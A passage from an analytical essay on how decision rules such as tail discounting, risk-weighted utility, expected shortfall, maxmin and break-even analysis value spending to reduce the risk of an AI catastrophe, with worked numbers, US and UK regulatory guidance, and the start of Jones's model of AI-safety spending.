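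The answer also depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 2 million, so that the project's one-in-a-million chance of success counts. But if the analyst lists success separately for each of the fifty years in which the catastrophe might have come, each entry has a probability of about 1 in 50 million, so the analyst ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, make the same objection with a 50% chance of ten years of happy life, which could go in countless slightly different ways, each too unlikely to count.

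Small reductions in risk also add up. A thousand projects that each lower the risk by one in a million would together lower it by 0.1 percentage points, saving 8 million lives in expectation. A government with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would reject every project if it assessed them separately, but accept them all if it assessed them as one programme. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores an unlikely state of the world becomes indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one.

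Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying it to the ends of the distribution instead of to individual outcomes. Their version, tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. The result then doesn't depend on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes.

The result still depends on whether the analyst ranks cases by the difference the project makes or by what happens to the world. Suppose the rule ignores the best and worst 0.1% of cases. If the analyst ranks them by the difference the project makes, its one success in a million is in the ignored part, so the project is worth nothing. If the analyst ranks them by what happens to the world, catastrophes make up the worst 5%. Ignoring the worst 0.1% leaves 4.9% of all cases, and the project lowers that share by one case in a million, so it is still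 worth about 8,000 lives.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen reaches a similar conclusion about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be a main concern today. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, even though it blocks Pascal's mugging. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the repaired rule either still endorses some extreme long shots or leads to circular preferences.

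### Weighting outcomes by rank

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility has no threshold. It gives each outcome a weight that depends on its place in the ranking from worst to best:

value = sum over outcomes x of [r(chance of x or better) − r(chance of better than x)] × u(x)

Here u is utility, and r is a risk function that rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Someone who dislikes risk has an r that lies below p. With two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, the formula reduces to

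value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of saving 100 lives is worth 25 lives instead of 50. If the analyst counts only the difference the project makes, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion lives is worth (one in a million)² × 8 billion, or 0.008 lives, far less than saving 1,000 lives for certain.

The result reverses if the analyst applies the same function to the whole outcome. The project raises the chance that humanity survives from 95% to 95.0001%. Its value is then

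8 billion × (0.950001² − 0.95²) ≈ 15,200 lives

which is almost twice its expected value. Survival is now the likely outcome and catastrophe the bad one, and an aversion to risk gives extra weight to bad outcomes. With this r, the weight on a small change in the chance of survival is twice that chance, so risk aversion raises the project's value if the total risk is below 50% and lowers it if the risk is higher.

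Risk aversion favours insurance against catastrophe and counts against lottery tickets, and the AI project can be seen as either. Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* applies the theory to a donor's choice between a certain small good and an unlikely large one. It also finds that risk aversion can be a reason to divide money between several charities.

Extinction may not be the worst outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can reverse the case for preventing extinction, because humanity might survive into a long and miserable future. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival leads to either a good future worth 100 or a terrible one worth −100. If the good future has a 65% chance, the expected value of survival is 30.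 Weighting that chance by r(p) = p² lowers the value to −100 + 0.65² × 200, or −15.5, which is worse than extinction. The chance of a good future must exceed about 71% for survival to be better than extinction. For an analyst with this attitude to risk, improving the future that survivors would have may be worth more than only making survival more likely.

### Averaging the worst cases

Banks and insurers often summarise extreme losses with expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. It builds on value at risk (VaR), which is the loss that the actual outcome stays within with a given probability. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* recommends both measures for AI systems and defines expected shortfall at confidence level c as

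ES = 1 ÷ (1 − c) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from c to 1

Expected shortfall at c = 90% is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. If catastrophe has a 5% chance and nothing else goes wrong, half of those cases are catastrophes, so the expected shortfall is 4 billion lives. The AI project lowers it by 80,000 lives. This is ten times the project's expected value because expected shortfall averages the benefit over only a tenth of the cases.

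At c = 99%, the project has no value under this measure. The worst 1% of cases are all catastrophes with or without it, so the expected shortfall stays at 8 billion. Even a programme that cut the total risk from 5% to 2% would have no value. Expected shortfall is therefore a poor guide when the probability of catastrophe is greater than the share of cases being averaged. It also doesn't solve the problem of an infinite mean. For a Pareto distribution, expected shortfall is α ÷ (α − 1) times the value at risk if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

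The table shows the project's value in lives under each method. The alternative is worth 1,000 lives under every method, assuming it saves them whatever else happens.

| Method | Counting only the difference made | Whole outcome, total risk 5% | Whole outcome, total risk 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ignoring the best and worst 0.1% | 0 | about 8,000 | 0 |
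| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0.008 | 15,200 | 16,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 0 | 0 | 800,000 |

Counting only the difference a project makes suits a donor who wants to be confident of having achieved something. It is harder to defend for a government, because citizens care about whether they die, not which project saved them. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already looks at the risk each person faces. The AI project lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million, which at a VSL of $1 million is worth $1 per person, or $8 billion in total, and it costs $10 million. Regulators count equally small reductions in each person's risk when they value road safety or clean air. Those policies save a fairly predictable number of people, whereas the AI project saves everyone or no one, so a government that dislikes all-or-nothing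 gambles might treat the two differently.

### Timid, reckless or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

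The general argument runs as follows:

1. A slight cut in the probability of a payoff can always be made up for by some larger, finite payoff.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. Starting from any payoff that is certain, a finite number of slight cuts can bring its probability down to any level above zero, however tiny.
4. So for any certain payoff and any tiny probability, there is a finite payoff so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the certainty.

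Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts the conclusion and timid if it rejects the first premise. Anyone who finds both kinds of theory unacceptable has to reject the second premise, transitivity.

The proof doesn't show that 8 billion lives is a large enough payoff. Going from certainty to a one-in-a-million chance takes about 13,800 successive 0.1% cuts in probability. Someone who accepts each cut in return for a payoff 0.115% larger will choose the AI project over the certain 1,000 lives. Someone who demands 0.2% more each time will reject it and require about 10¹⁵ lives, the same payoff needed under r(p) = p². Risk weighting therefore raises the payoff needed to justify accepting a very small chance of success but doesn't rule out accepting it, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. There aren't 10¹⁵ people alive, so the trilemma matters most to analysts who count future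 generations.

Bounded utility is the most natural form of timidity, but it has problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine that has a 10% chance of running and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An improved version looks clearly better, because it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where it runs and 999 in the rest. After a thousand such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory that ranks the original machine above the final one must either reject at least one of the improvements or give up transitivity.

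Timidity can also make a choice depend on events that nobody can influence. If value has an upper limit and distant galaxies are already full of happy lives, saving people on Earth adds almost no value. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses a similar argument in *In defence of fanaticism*, which defends choosing a tiny chance of a vast good over a modest good that is certain, as expected value theory implies we should. Wilkinson argues that if we always reject such gambles, the right choice today can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

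Recklessness also has uncomfortable implications. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any certain finite payoff. They also show that if someone is unsure which theory is right and handles that uncertainty by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes their choices reckless.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, defends expected value by arguing that each decision is part of a long series. Over the whole series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This argument works well for a government that approves thousands of road schemes, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. It is weaker for the AI project, because a funder would need about 690,000 independent projects of this kind to have an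 even chance that at least one succeeds. Also, once one project has saved humanity from a catastrophe, another cannot save it from the same one.

None of these arguments settles whether to take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people. The AI project is much less extreme than the devil's last ticket, so someone can refuse the ticket and still fund the project. Two more practical worries are that the evidence for the one-in-a-million figure may be weak and that the project may make a catastrophe more likely.

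### Risk attitudes and projects that backfire

Rethink Priorities has tested how much these choices matter for real funding decisions. In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy distinguishes three attitudes: a special concern with avoiding the worst outcomes, a dislike of making no difference or doing harm, and a dislike of unknown probabilities. Duffy applies them to two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The riskier project has the higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

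Even a slight aversion to making no difference, or to doing harm, made the riskier project worse than doing nothing. The safer project remained better than doing nothing at low levels of this aversion but not at moderate ones. Duffy illustrates a moderate level with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and gambling on saving 1,000. The gamble has the higher expected value once its chance of success exceeds 1%. Someone who requires at least a 3% chance would not give to any of the existential-risk projects in the study. If that person's risk function is a power of p, it is about p^1.31, far milder than p². The AI project above would then be worth about 100 lives, still only a tenth of the certain alternative.

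A strong enough dislike of unknown probabilities also made the riskier project worse than doing nothing, while projects that were likely to have an effect and unlikely to backfire still did well. Wanting to avoid the worst outcomes generally favoured work on existential risk, but Clatterbuck warns that it can count against a project that is likely enough to backfire.

Both reports used rough inputs. In *Some notes from trying out Rethink Priorities' new cross-cause cost-effectiveness model*, a user was surprised that an AI safety project costing over $10 billion had no effect in more than 99.6% of simulations. Rethink Priorities asked users of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* to take the default settings lightly.

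Its newer model, which it launched in May 2026, scores real charitable funds. One of its settings distrusts the most optimistic simulations. It counts results up to the 97.5th percentile in full, then reduces their weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives these scores for a donor who cares about people in all future periods and gives no weight to animals:

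| Fund | Expected value | Distrusting the top results |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund falls from far above GiveWell to the bottom of the table. For its adjusted score to be so negative, its expected harms must be at least 2.6 × 10³¹, so its expected benefits can exceed them by only about 4%. Slightly more pessimistic assumptions about backfiring would therefore make its score negative even for someone with no aversion to risk. By the same calculation, the biosecurity fund's expected benefits could be up to about 23 times its expected harms.

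The setting also discounts the most extreme benefits but not the most extreme harms. A project whose benefits all lie in the top 0.1% of simulations will get a negative score if it has any chance of doing harm. The negative scores therefore result partly from this rule. In its *Methodology*, Rethink Priorities calls the 2.5% cut-off a judgement call and says a different one would have produced different results.

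Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes another of the model's settings, which keeps all the benefits but multiplies harms by five. Suppose the AI project also has a 3-in-10-million chance of causing the catastrophe. Without the multiplier, its expected value falls from 8,000 lives to 5,600, which is still more than the certain 1,000. With harms multiplied by five, its value is 8,000 − 12,000, or −4,000 lives. If the chance of causing the catastrophe were 1 in 10 million, the value would be 4,000 lives, so the choice under this setting depends on how likely the project is to cause harm.

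In what Clatterbuck calls a speculative ranking of kinds of AI work, governance and evaluations of AI systems look fairly safe under every kind of risk aversion. A pause in AI development looks riskier because it could let malicious actors get ahead, and designing new agentic abilities looks worst. The ranking is based on judgement rather than the model, but it suggests that a risk-averse government should ask how a measure could backfire before asking how much good it might do.

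A donor who can't decide between attitudes to risk has to combine them, and the result depends on both the attitudes and the method of combining them. Suppose a donor with $10 million gives 80% weight to the sceptical scores and 20% to the ordinary expected values. If the donor divides the money by those weights and allocates each share according to one view, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor instead averages the scores, biosecurity gets everything, because a fifth of its expected value is far larger than any score GiveWell could get. This is the spread of recklessness that Beckstead and Thomas describe. The AI fund's average score is about −2 × 10³¹, and it would stay negative unless the donor gave the ordinary expected values more than 96% of the weight.

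## Choosing when no single distribution is justified

The methods in the previous section take the probabilities as given and change how much weight they get. But published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the evidence doesn't justify a single probability distribution.

An expensive programme shows how much this can matter. It would cost the United States $1 trillion and cut the probability of an AI catastrophe, p, by 1% of itself, for example from 5% to 4.95%. The catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, whose lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion at a VSL of $10 million. In expectation,

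net benefit = p × 1% × $3.4 quadrillion − $1 trillion

The programme gains $2.4 trillion if p is 10% and loses $966 billion if p is 0.1%. In this example, the evidence shows only that p lies somewhere between these two values.

One analyst treats every value in the range as equally likely. This uniform distribution has a mean of 5.05%, at which the programme gains $717 billion. Another analyst thinks p is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of p. This log-uniform distribution has a mean of (10% − 0.1%) ÷ ln(100), or about 2.15%, at which the programme loses $269 billion. Both analysts could describe their choice as neutral. The log-uniform density has the same form as Weitzman's prior with k = 1, so Millner's doubts about that prior apply here.

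### Known and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a rational person would treat the two alike. He set out axioms for consistent choice and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if maximising expected utility under one probability distribution. Under one axiom, the sure-thing principle, an event in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them.

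In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg challenged the assumption that people choose as if they assign a single probability to each outcome. He described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn, most people choose red. But if both bets also pay out on yellow, most people choose the bet on black or yellow. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices, because the first implies that it is less than one in three and the second implies that it is more.

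Defenders of Savage regard this pattern as a mistake. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that someone free to bet on any colour could toss a coin to choose between black and yellow. The chance of winning is then one in three whatever the mix, the same as for red. But someone who may bet only on red or black can't do this, and many people still prefer the known odds after hearing the argument.

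Savage's theorem also does not determine which distribution a person should hold. Both analysts in the example obey the axioms, yet one would adopt the programme and the other would reject it. A government that accepts the theorem still has to defend its distribution to people who would have chosen another.

### The break-even probability

An analyst can avoid choosing a distribution by turning the calculation round. Break-even analysis finds the value of an uncertain quantity at which benefits equal costs, so that people need only judge whether the true value is higher. For the programme,

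break-even p = $1 trillion ÷ (1% × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 2.9%

The uniform distribution has 71% of its probability above 2.9%, and the log-uniform has 27%. Expert opinion doesn't settle whether the risk is above 2.9% either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's two medians for 2100 (2% and 10%, for a milder disaster) lie on either side of that value.

The dispute disappears if the programme achieves the same reduction for $10 billion, because the break-even probability falls to 0.03%, below the whole range. Even if p is 0.1%, the programme's expected net benefit is $24 billion, so everyone who accepts the range and the size of the effect should support it.

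The size of the effect is often as uncertain as the risk, though. The benefit depends on the product of the two, and the $1 trillion programme breaks even if it lowers the absolute probability of catastrophe by 1 in 3,400. That means removing 0.29% of the risk if p is 10%, or 29% if p is 0.1%. Reporting only the break-even probability of 2.9% treats the 1% cut in risk as known.

### Maxmin expected utility

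If the break-even value lies inside the range, the analyst needs another rule. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms, weaker than Savage's, for a person who holds a set of distributions. Under the resulting rule, called maxmin expected utility, the person calculates each option's expected utility under the distribution in the set that is worst for that option, then chooses the option with the highest result. This explains why people prefer to bet on red over black in Ellsberg's urn, since the chance of black could be as low as zero while the chance of red is always one in three.

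For the programme, with utility measured in dollars, the worst case has p at 10% whether or not the government acts. The expected loss is $340 trillion without the programme. With it, p falls to 9.9% and the loss, including the cost, is $337.6 trillion. An analyst who follows maxmin therefore adopts the programme, and would do so at any cost up to $3.4 trillion. (Lashkari has proposed applying maxmin to Jones's model of spending on AI safety.)

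The main objection is that the decision depends entirely on the most pessimistic distribution in the set. If someone persuades the analyst that p might be 20%, the acceptable cost doubles to $6.8 trillion, even if the case for 20% is weak. Gilboa and Schmeidler don't require the set to contain every distribution that the evidence allows, so the analyst can leave out far-fetched ones. But the decision then depends on which distributions the analyst considers far-fetched.

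The answer also depends on whether the analyst applies the rule to the whole outcome or only to the difference the programme makes. If only the difference counts, the worst case is a p of 0.1%, where the programme loses $966 billion, so the analyst rejects it. As with risk aversion, looking at the whole outcome makes more sense for a government.

Extreme pessimism can even lead the analyst to recommend doing nothing. If the set includes a distribution under which catastrophe is certain whatever the government does, the programme's worst case is the catastrophe plus the programme's $1 trillion cost. The analyst then rejects the programme, and would do so even if it cost only a dollar.

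### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme theory in 2005. The analyst gives each distribution a weight, and then calculates

value = weighted average of φ(expected utility under each distribution)

If φ is a straight line, this gives the same ranking as ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, distributions with bad expected results count for more than their weights. As the bend gets sharper, the theory approaches maxmin.

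An analyst might give 99% weight to a p of 0.1% and 1% weight to a p of 10%. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.2%, so on ordinary expected value the programme is worth at most $68 billion. Suppose, however, that the analyst dislikes ambiguity enough to minimise the average of the squared expected losses. The expected loss is a hundred times larger if p is 10% than if it is 0.1%, and its square is ten thousand times larger. The acceptable cost rises to $1.55 trillion, and the analyst adopts the programme.

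With a power of 1.5 instead of 2, the acceptable cost is only about $340 billion, and the analyst rejects it. Choices between small bets can show that people dislike ambiguity, but they are poor evidence for the shape of φ when losses reach hundreds of trillions of dollars. The theory also requires a weight for every distribution, and an analyst who can't justify one distribution for p may also be unable to justify weights on several.

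### Minimax regret

Savage also discussed a rule that requires no weights. An option's regret in a given case is the gap between its result and the best option's result in that case. The analyst chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The government's regret is $966 billion if it adopts the programme and p is 0.1%, and $2.4 trillion if it rejects the programme and p is 10%. Adopting has the smaller maximum regret, so the government should adopt under minimax regret. With only two options and a net benefit that rises linearly with p, this rule always gives the same choice as setting p to the midpoint of the range, here 5.05%. It is therefore less cautious than maxmin, but it still depends on the ends of the range.

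If the government can buy part of the programme, with cost and effect both proportional to the share it buys, it can do better by this rule. Buying 71% limits its regret to $689 billion at either end of the range.

The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. For example, the government might also consider a subsidy for faster AI development that would gain $2 trillion if p is 0.1% and lose $10 trillion if p is 10%. The subsidy's largest regret is $12.4 trillion, so minimax regret rejects it. But its possible gain raises the programme's largest regret to $2.97 trillion, while the largest regret from doing nothing stays at $2.4 trillion, so the government now does nothing, although neither the programme nor the risk has changed.

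| Method | Highest acceptable cost | Programme at $1 trillion | Programme at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, uniform | $1.72 trillion | Adopt | Adopt |
| Expected value, log-uniform | $731 billion | Reject | Adopt |
| Maxmin, whole outcome | $3.4 trillion | Adopt | Adopt |
| Maxmin, only the difference made | $34 billion | Reject | Adopt |
| Smooth, squared losses, weights of 99% and 1% | $1.55 trillion | Adopt | Adopt |
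| Minimax regret, all or nothing | $1.72 trillion | Adopt | Adopt |

### A policy that could cause the catastrophe

The results so far rest on the assumption that the programme can only help. Clatterbuck warns that a pause in AI development could backfire, which is a reason to drop that assumption. Suppose the programme may itself raise the probability of catastrophe by an unknown amount between zero and D.

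An analyst who follows maxmin will now reject the $1 trillion programme if D is above 0.07 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,400, because the harm from backfiring in the worst case is then larger than the gain. Under minimax regret, the limit is lower, at about 1 in 2,400. An analyst who uses expected value gets the same limit as under minimax regret if they treat all values of p, and all values between zero and D, as equally likely.

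The $10 billion programme is worthwhile across the whole range of p only if D is below about 1 in 140,000, so it is less robust than it looked. A low price can keep a policy worthwhile despite disagreement over the size of the risk, but it does little to justify a policy that might make the risk worse. Caution is not a reason to prefer either option here, because a catastrophe is conceivable both with and without the policy.

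### What it is worth to find out

The government could also try to learn p before it decides. In the simplest version p is either 0.1% or 10%, with both equally likely, and the programme can't backfire:

| Net benefit | p = 0.1% | p = 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | −$966 billion | $2.4 trillion | $717 billion |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn p, then decide | 0 | $2.4 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

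The value of perfect information is $1.2 trillion minus $717 billion, or $483 billion. If the lower probability has an 80% chance of being right, the government would reject the programme without more information, and the value is almost the same at $480 billion. In that case, the research would keep the government from rejecting a worthwhile programme rather than from wasting $1 trillion.

If the two values of p are equally likely at the start, a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth $146 billion. A study that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the programme would still have a positive expected net benefit (about $44 billion) after a reassuring result, and the government would adopt it anyway. A study can change the decision only if it is right more than 71% of the time. For the $10 billion programme, even a perfect study would be worth nothing, because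 the programme's benefits exceed its cost at both values of p.

Research also takes time, and the danger continues in the meantime. If waiting for a perfect answer would sacrifice more than 28% of the programme's benefit, the government should adopt the programme immediately.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Delay is worth more if one of the options is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of wild land. A society can still build later if it waits, but it can't restore the land after building, even if the land turns out to have been more valuable wild.

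The same reasoning applies to releasing a powerful AI system. Imagine one that would bring benefits of $100 billion a year for ten years but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would eventually cause a loss of $5 trillion. Nobody can withdraw it after release, perhaps because people have copied it. The choice is between:

- Releasing it now, which gains $1 trillion in benefits and has an expected loss of $500 billion, for a net $500 billion.
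- Waiting a year for tests that would reveal any flaw, which gives a 90% chance of nine years of benefits, or $810 billion on average.

Waiting is better by $310 billion, even though an immediate release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the developer can withdraw the system after a year without harm, an immediate release is better. It is then worth $910 billion, because the first year's benefits are added to the $810 billion.

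Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman build this into a model of many industries in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). Society doesn't know whether a new technology is prone to disastrous misuse, and grows more confident that it's safe the longer it goes without a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that adopted the technology can't switch back. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the potential damage grows faster too.

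The case for delay is weaker if people can learn about the flaws only through use and not through tests before release. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, through deaths that better medicines would have prevented or by letting a less careful developer take the lead. In the example, waiting remains the better choice unless it raises the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by more than 6.2 percentage points.

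The trillion-dollar programme is also irreversible, because a government can't recover the money it spends. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to delay a safety programme as well as a reason to delay the technology. An analyst has to compare what the government would lose by waiting in each case.

### Official guidance in the United States

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB published it in 2003 and revised it in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Febrizio, Hay and Xie, describes how the revision differs from its draft. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version, which OMB did on 12 February 2025. A White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, shows no later change to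 the circular.

Under the circular's 2003 text, agencies provide a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year. If they can't quantify an important benefit, OMB asks them for a break-even (or "threshold") analysis. If the science is too uncertain to support probabilities, they may present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. They may also consider deferring a rule until better data arrive. The circular doesn't prescribe maxmin, minimax regret or any other rule for choosing between the scenarios, so the officials who make the decision must use their own judgement.

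An agency can also respond to uncertainty by not putting a money value on benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency thought its figures for avoided illness had suggested more certainty than was warranted. It would stop monetising these benefits while it looked for other methods, but would still report the cuts in emissions. Mondaq notes that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits, so the change doesn't abolish the standards.

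When a decision rests on net benefit, however, a missing value counts as zero unless someone corrects for it. Break-even analysis is a better response to the uncertainty than leaving the benefit out, because it shows how large the benefit must be to justify the cost without requiring an estimate of its actual size.

No official analysis of an AI rule appears to have included catastrophic losses. A break-even calculation would be easy to add. With the values used here, a rule that costs $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 3.4 million. An agency could claim that large a reduction for almost any rule, so the hard part would be showing that the rule lowers the risk at all and doesn't raise it.

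### Official guidance in the United Kingdom

The British equivalent, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), calls a break-even value a "switching value", meaning the value of a key variable at which an option stops being good value for money. Analysts have to calculate switching values for at least the preferred option, so a British analysis of the programme would have to report something like the 2.9%. They can also work out how much a benefit they can't price would have to be worth for the option to be good value, then explain whether the evidence makes that likely.

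HM Treasury's basic method for handling uncertainty suits catastrophes badly. It suggests a central estimate with a range around it, and defines the central estimate as the most likely value. For a catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening, the most likely loss is zero. Analysts may use an expected value instead, but don't have to. The Treasury also suggests the P90, the value that only one case in ten exceeds, but a catastrophe with a probability below 10% lies beyond it.

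HM Treasury acknowledges that such measures often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic, and tells analysts to consider these outcomes "proportionately". It mentions Monte Carlo analysis for costly and risky proposals. It also recommends real options analysis, which values the flexibility to change course as information arrives, but warns that the probabilities this requires can give a false impression of accuracy. Officials are not allowed to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio is below some threshold. The programme's ratio is 1.7 under the uniform distribution and 0.7 under the log-uniform one.

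British cost-benefit analysis also accounts for catastrophe through the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* includes 1.0% a year for catastrophic risk. This covers disruptions unconnected with the project, such as natural disasters, and a small premium for systemic risk. Adding 0.5% for pure time preference gives the 1.5% at which analysts discount effects on life and health. If the AI catastrophe were fifty years away, that rate would raise the programme's break-even probability from 2.9% to 6.2%. Without the catastrophe component, the break-even probability would be 3.8%. These rates may change, because the Treasury commissioned an independent review of its approach to discounting after several stakeholders raised concerns. The review was published as HM Treasury's *Green Book discount rate review 2026* (2026).

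### Should advisers report risks they can't quantify well?

Frank (2017) argues in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* that analysts can breach their duties as advisers by leaving out a poorly understood catastrophe, though doing so may seem like sticking to the evidence. Frank writes about climate economics, where some models allowed for very heavy losses and others ruled them out.

The argument starts from inductive risk, the risk of harm from reaching a wrong conclusion. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists should demand stronger evidence when testing the safety of drugs than when testing belt buckles, because errors about drugs do more harm. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't make such judgements, since they can report probabilities and let the decision-maker weigh the consequences. But someone has to choose the prior and the form of the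 model before scientists can report a probability, and officials often can't interpret a long list of alternatives. For instance, a minister would receive an estimate of 5.05% from the analyst who chose the uniform distribution, but 2.15% from the one who chose the log-uniform.

Frank concludes that advisers should be honest about uncertainty and, where the evidence permits more than one model, consider which mistake would be worse. For the climate, Frank thinks excessive optimism is the worse mistake, because the costs of excessive caution are better known and easier to manage. That favours a heavy-tailed model with an upper limit on what society would pay.

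The choice can change official numbers a lot. Frank cites a study by Simon Dietz in which climate damage could destroy up to 99% of consumption. With carbon dioxide stabilised at 550 parts per million, the average harm from a tonne of emissions was $224 or $378, depending on the discount rate and risk aversion. A US government working group using the same climate model got about $43. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the working group discounted the future more heavily.

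The working group said it did not adopt Weitzman's approach because economists disagreed about it and its results were very sensitive to assumptions. Frank replies that both objections apply to every model the group used. Averaging the plausible models would not account for the catastrophe if all of them leave it out.

Frank admits a weakness in the argument, which has an adviser sort models into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then choose among the acceptable ones by the consequences of error. One acceptable model may be somewhat better supported than another, and it isn't clear how much evidence the adviser should give up for the sake of caution. The economist Robert Pindyck goes further and doubts that such models are useful at all, because modellers can get almost any result by choosing the inputs. Weitzman himself suggested that economists might help most by stressing how inaccurate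 their estimates could be. Frank replies that the models can still inform a decision if nobody expects them to determine it.

The duty to be honest is easier to defend than a licence to choose the cautious model for the decision-maker. An adviser on the AI programme can meet that duty by giving the break-even value of 2.9%, the results under both distributions, and the reasons for and against each. A minister who sees only the more cautious model's result can't tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the adviser's caution.

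Frank's case for the cautious model also assumes that strong action against warming carries no plausible risk of causing a catastrophe itself, apart from unlimited spending, which an upper limit rules out. This may not hold for AI, because some AI policies might cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. An adviser who reports a poorly quantified chance that AI will kill everyone should therefore also report the chance that the policy backfires, even if the evidence for it is just as weak.

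## What published estimates say society should spend on AI safety

The best-known estimate of what society should spend on AI safety comes from Jones, who starts with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so Jones asks whether a similar sacrifice would be worthwhile. Jones doesn't claim that the pandemic response was the right size, and bases the estimate on a model.

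### Jones's model

A typical American has an income y and spends x of it on AI safety, which leaves y − x for consumption. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of T years. The best x is the one that maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the utility of consumption, with relative risk aversion of 2, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction. V is the value of a survivor's remaining life, and β discounts it by a factor of 0.99 a year. The baseline counts only people alive today.

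Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ0. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, so even unlimited spending leaves (1 − φ)δ0. Each of N people spends x, and α is the effectiveness of that spending. Jones sets α by asking what share ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety, which gives αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

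| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ0 | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a remaining life today | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

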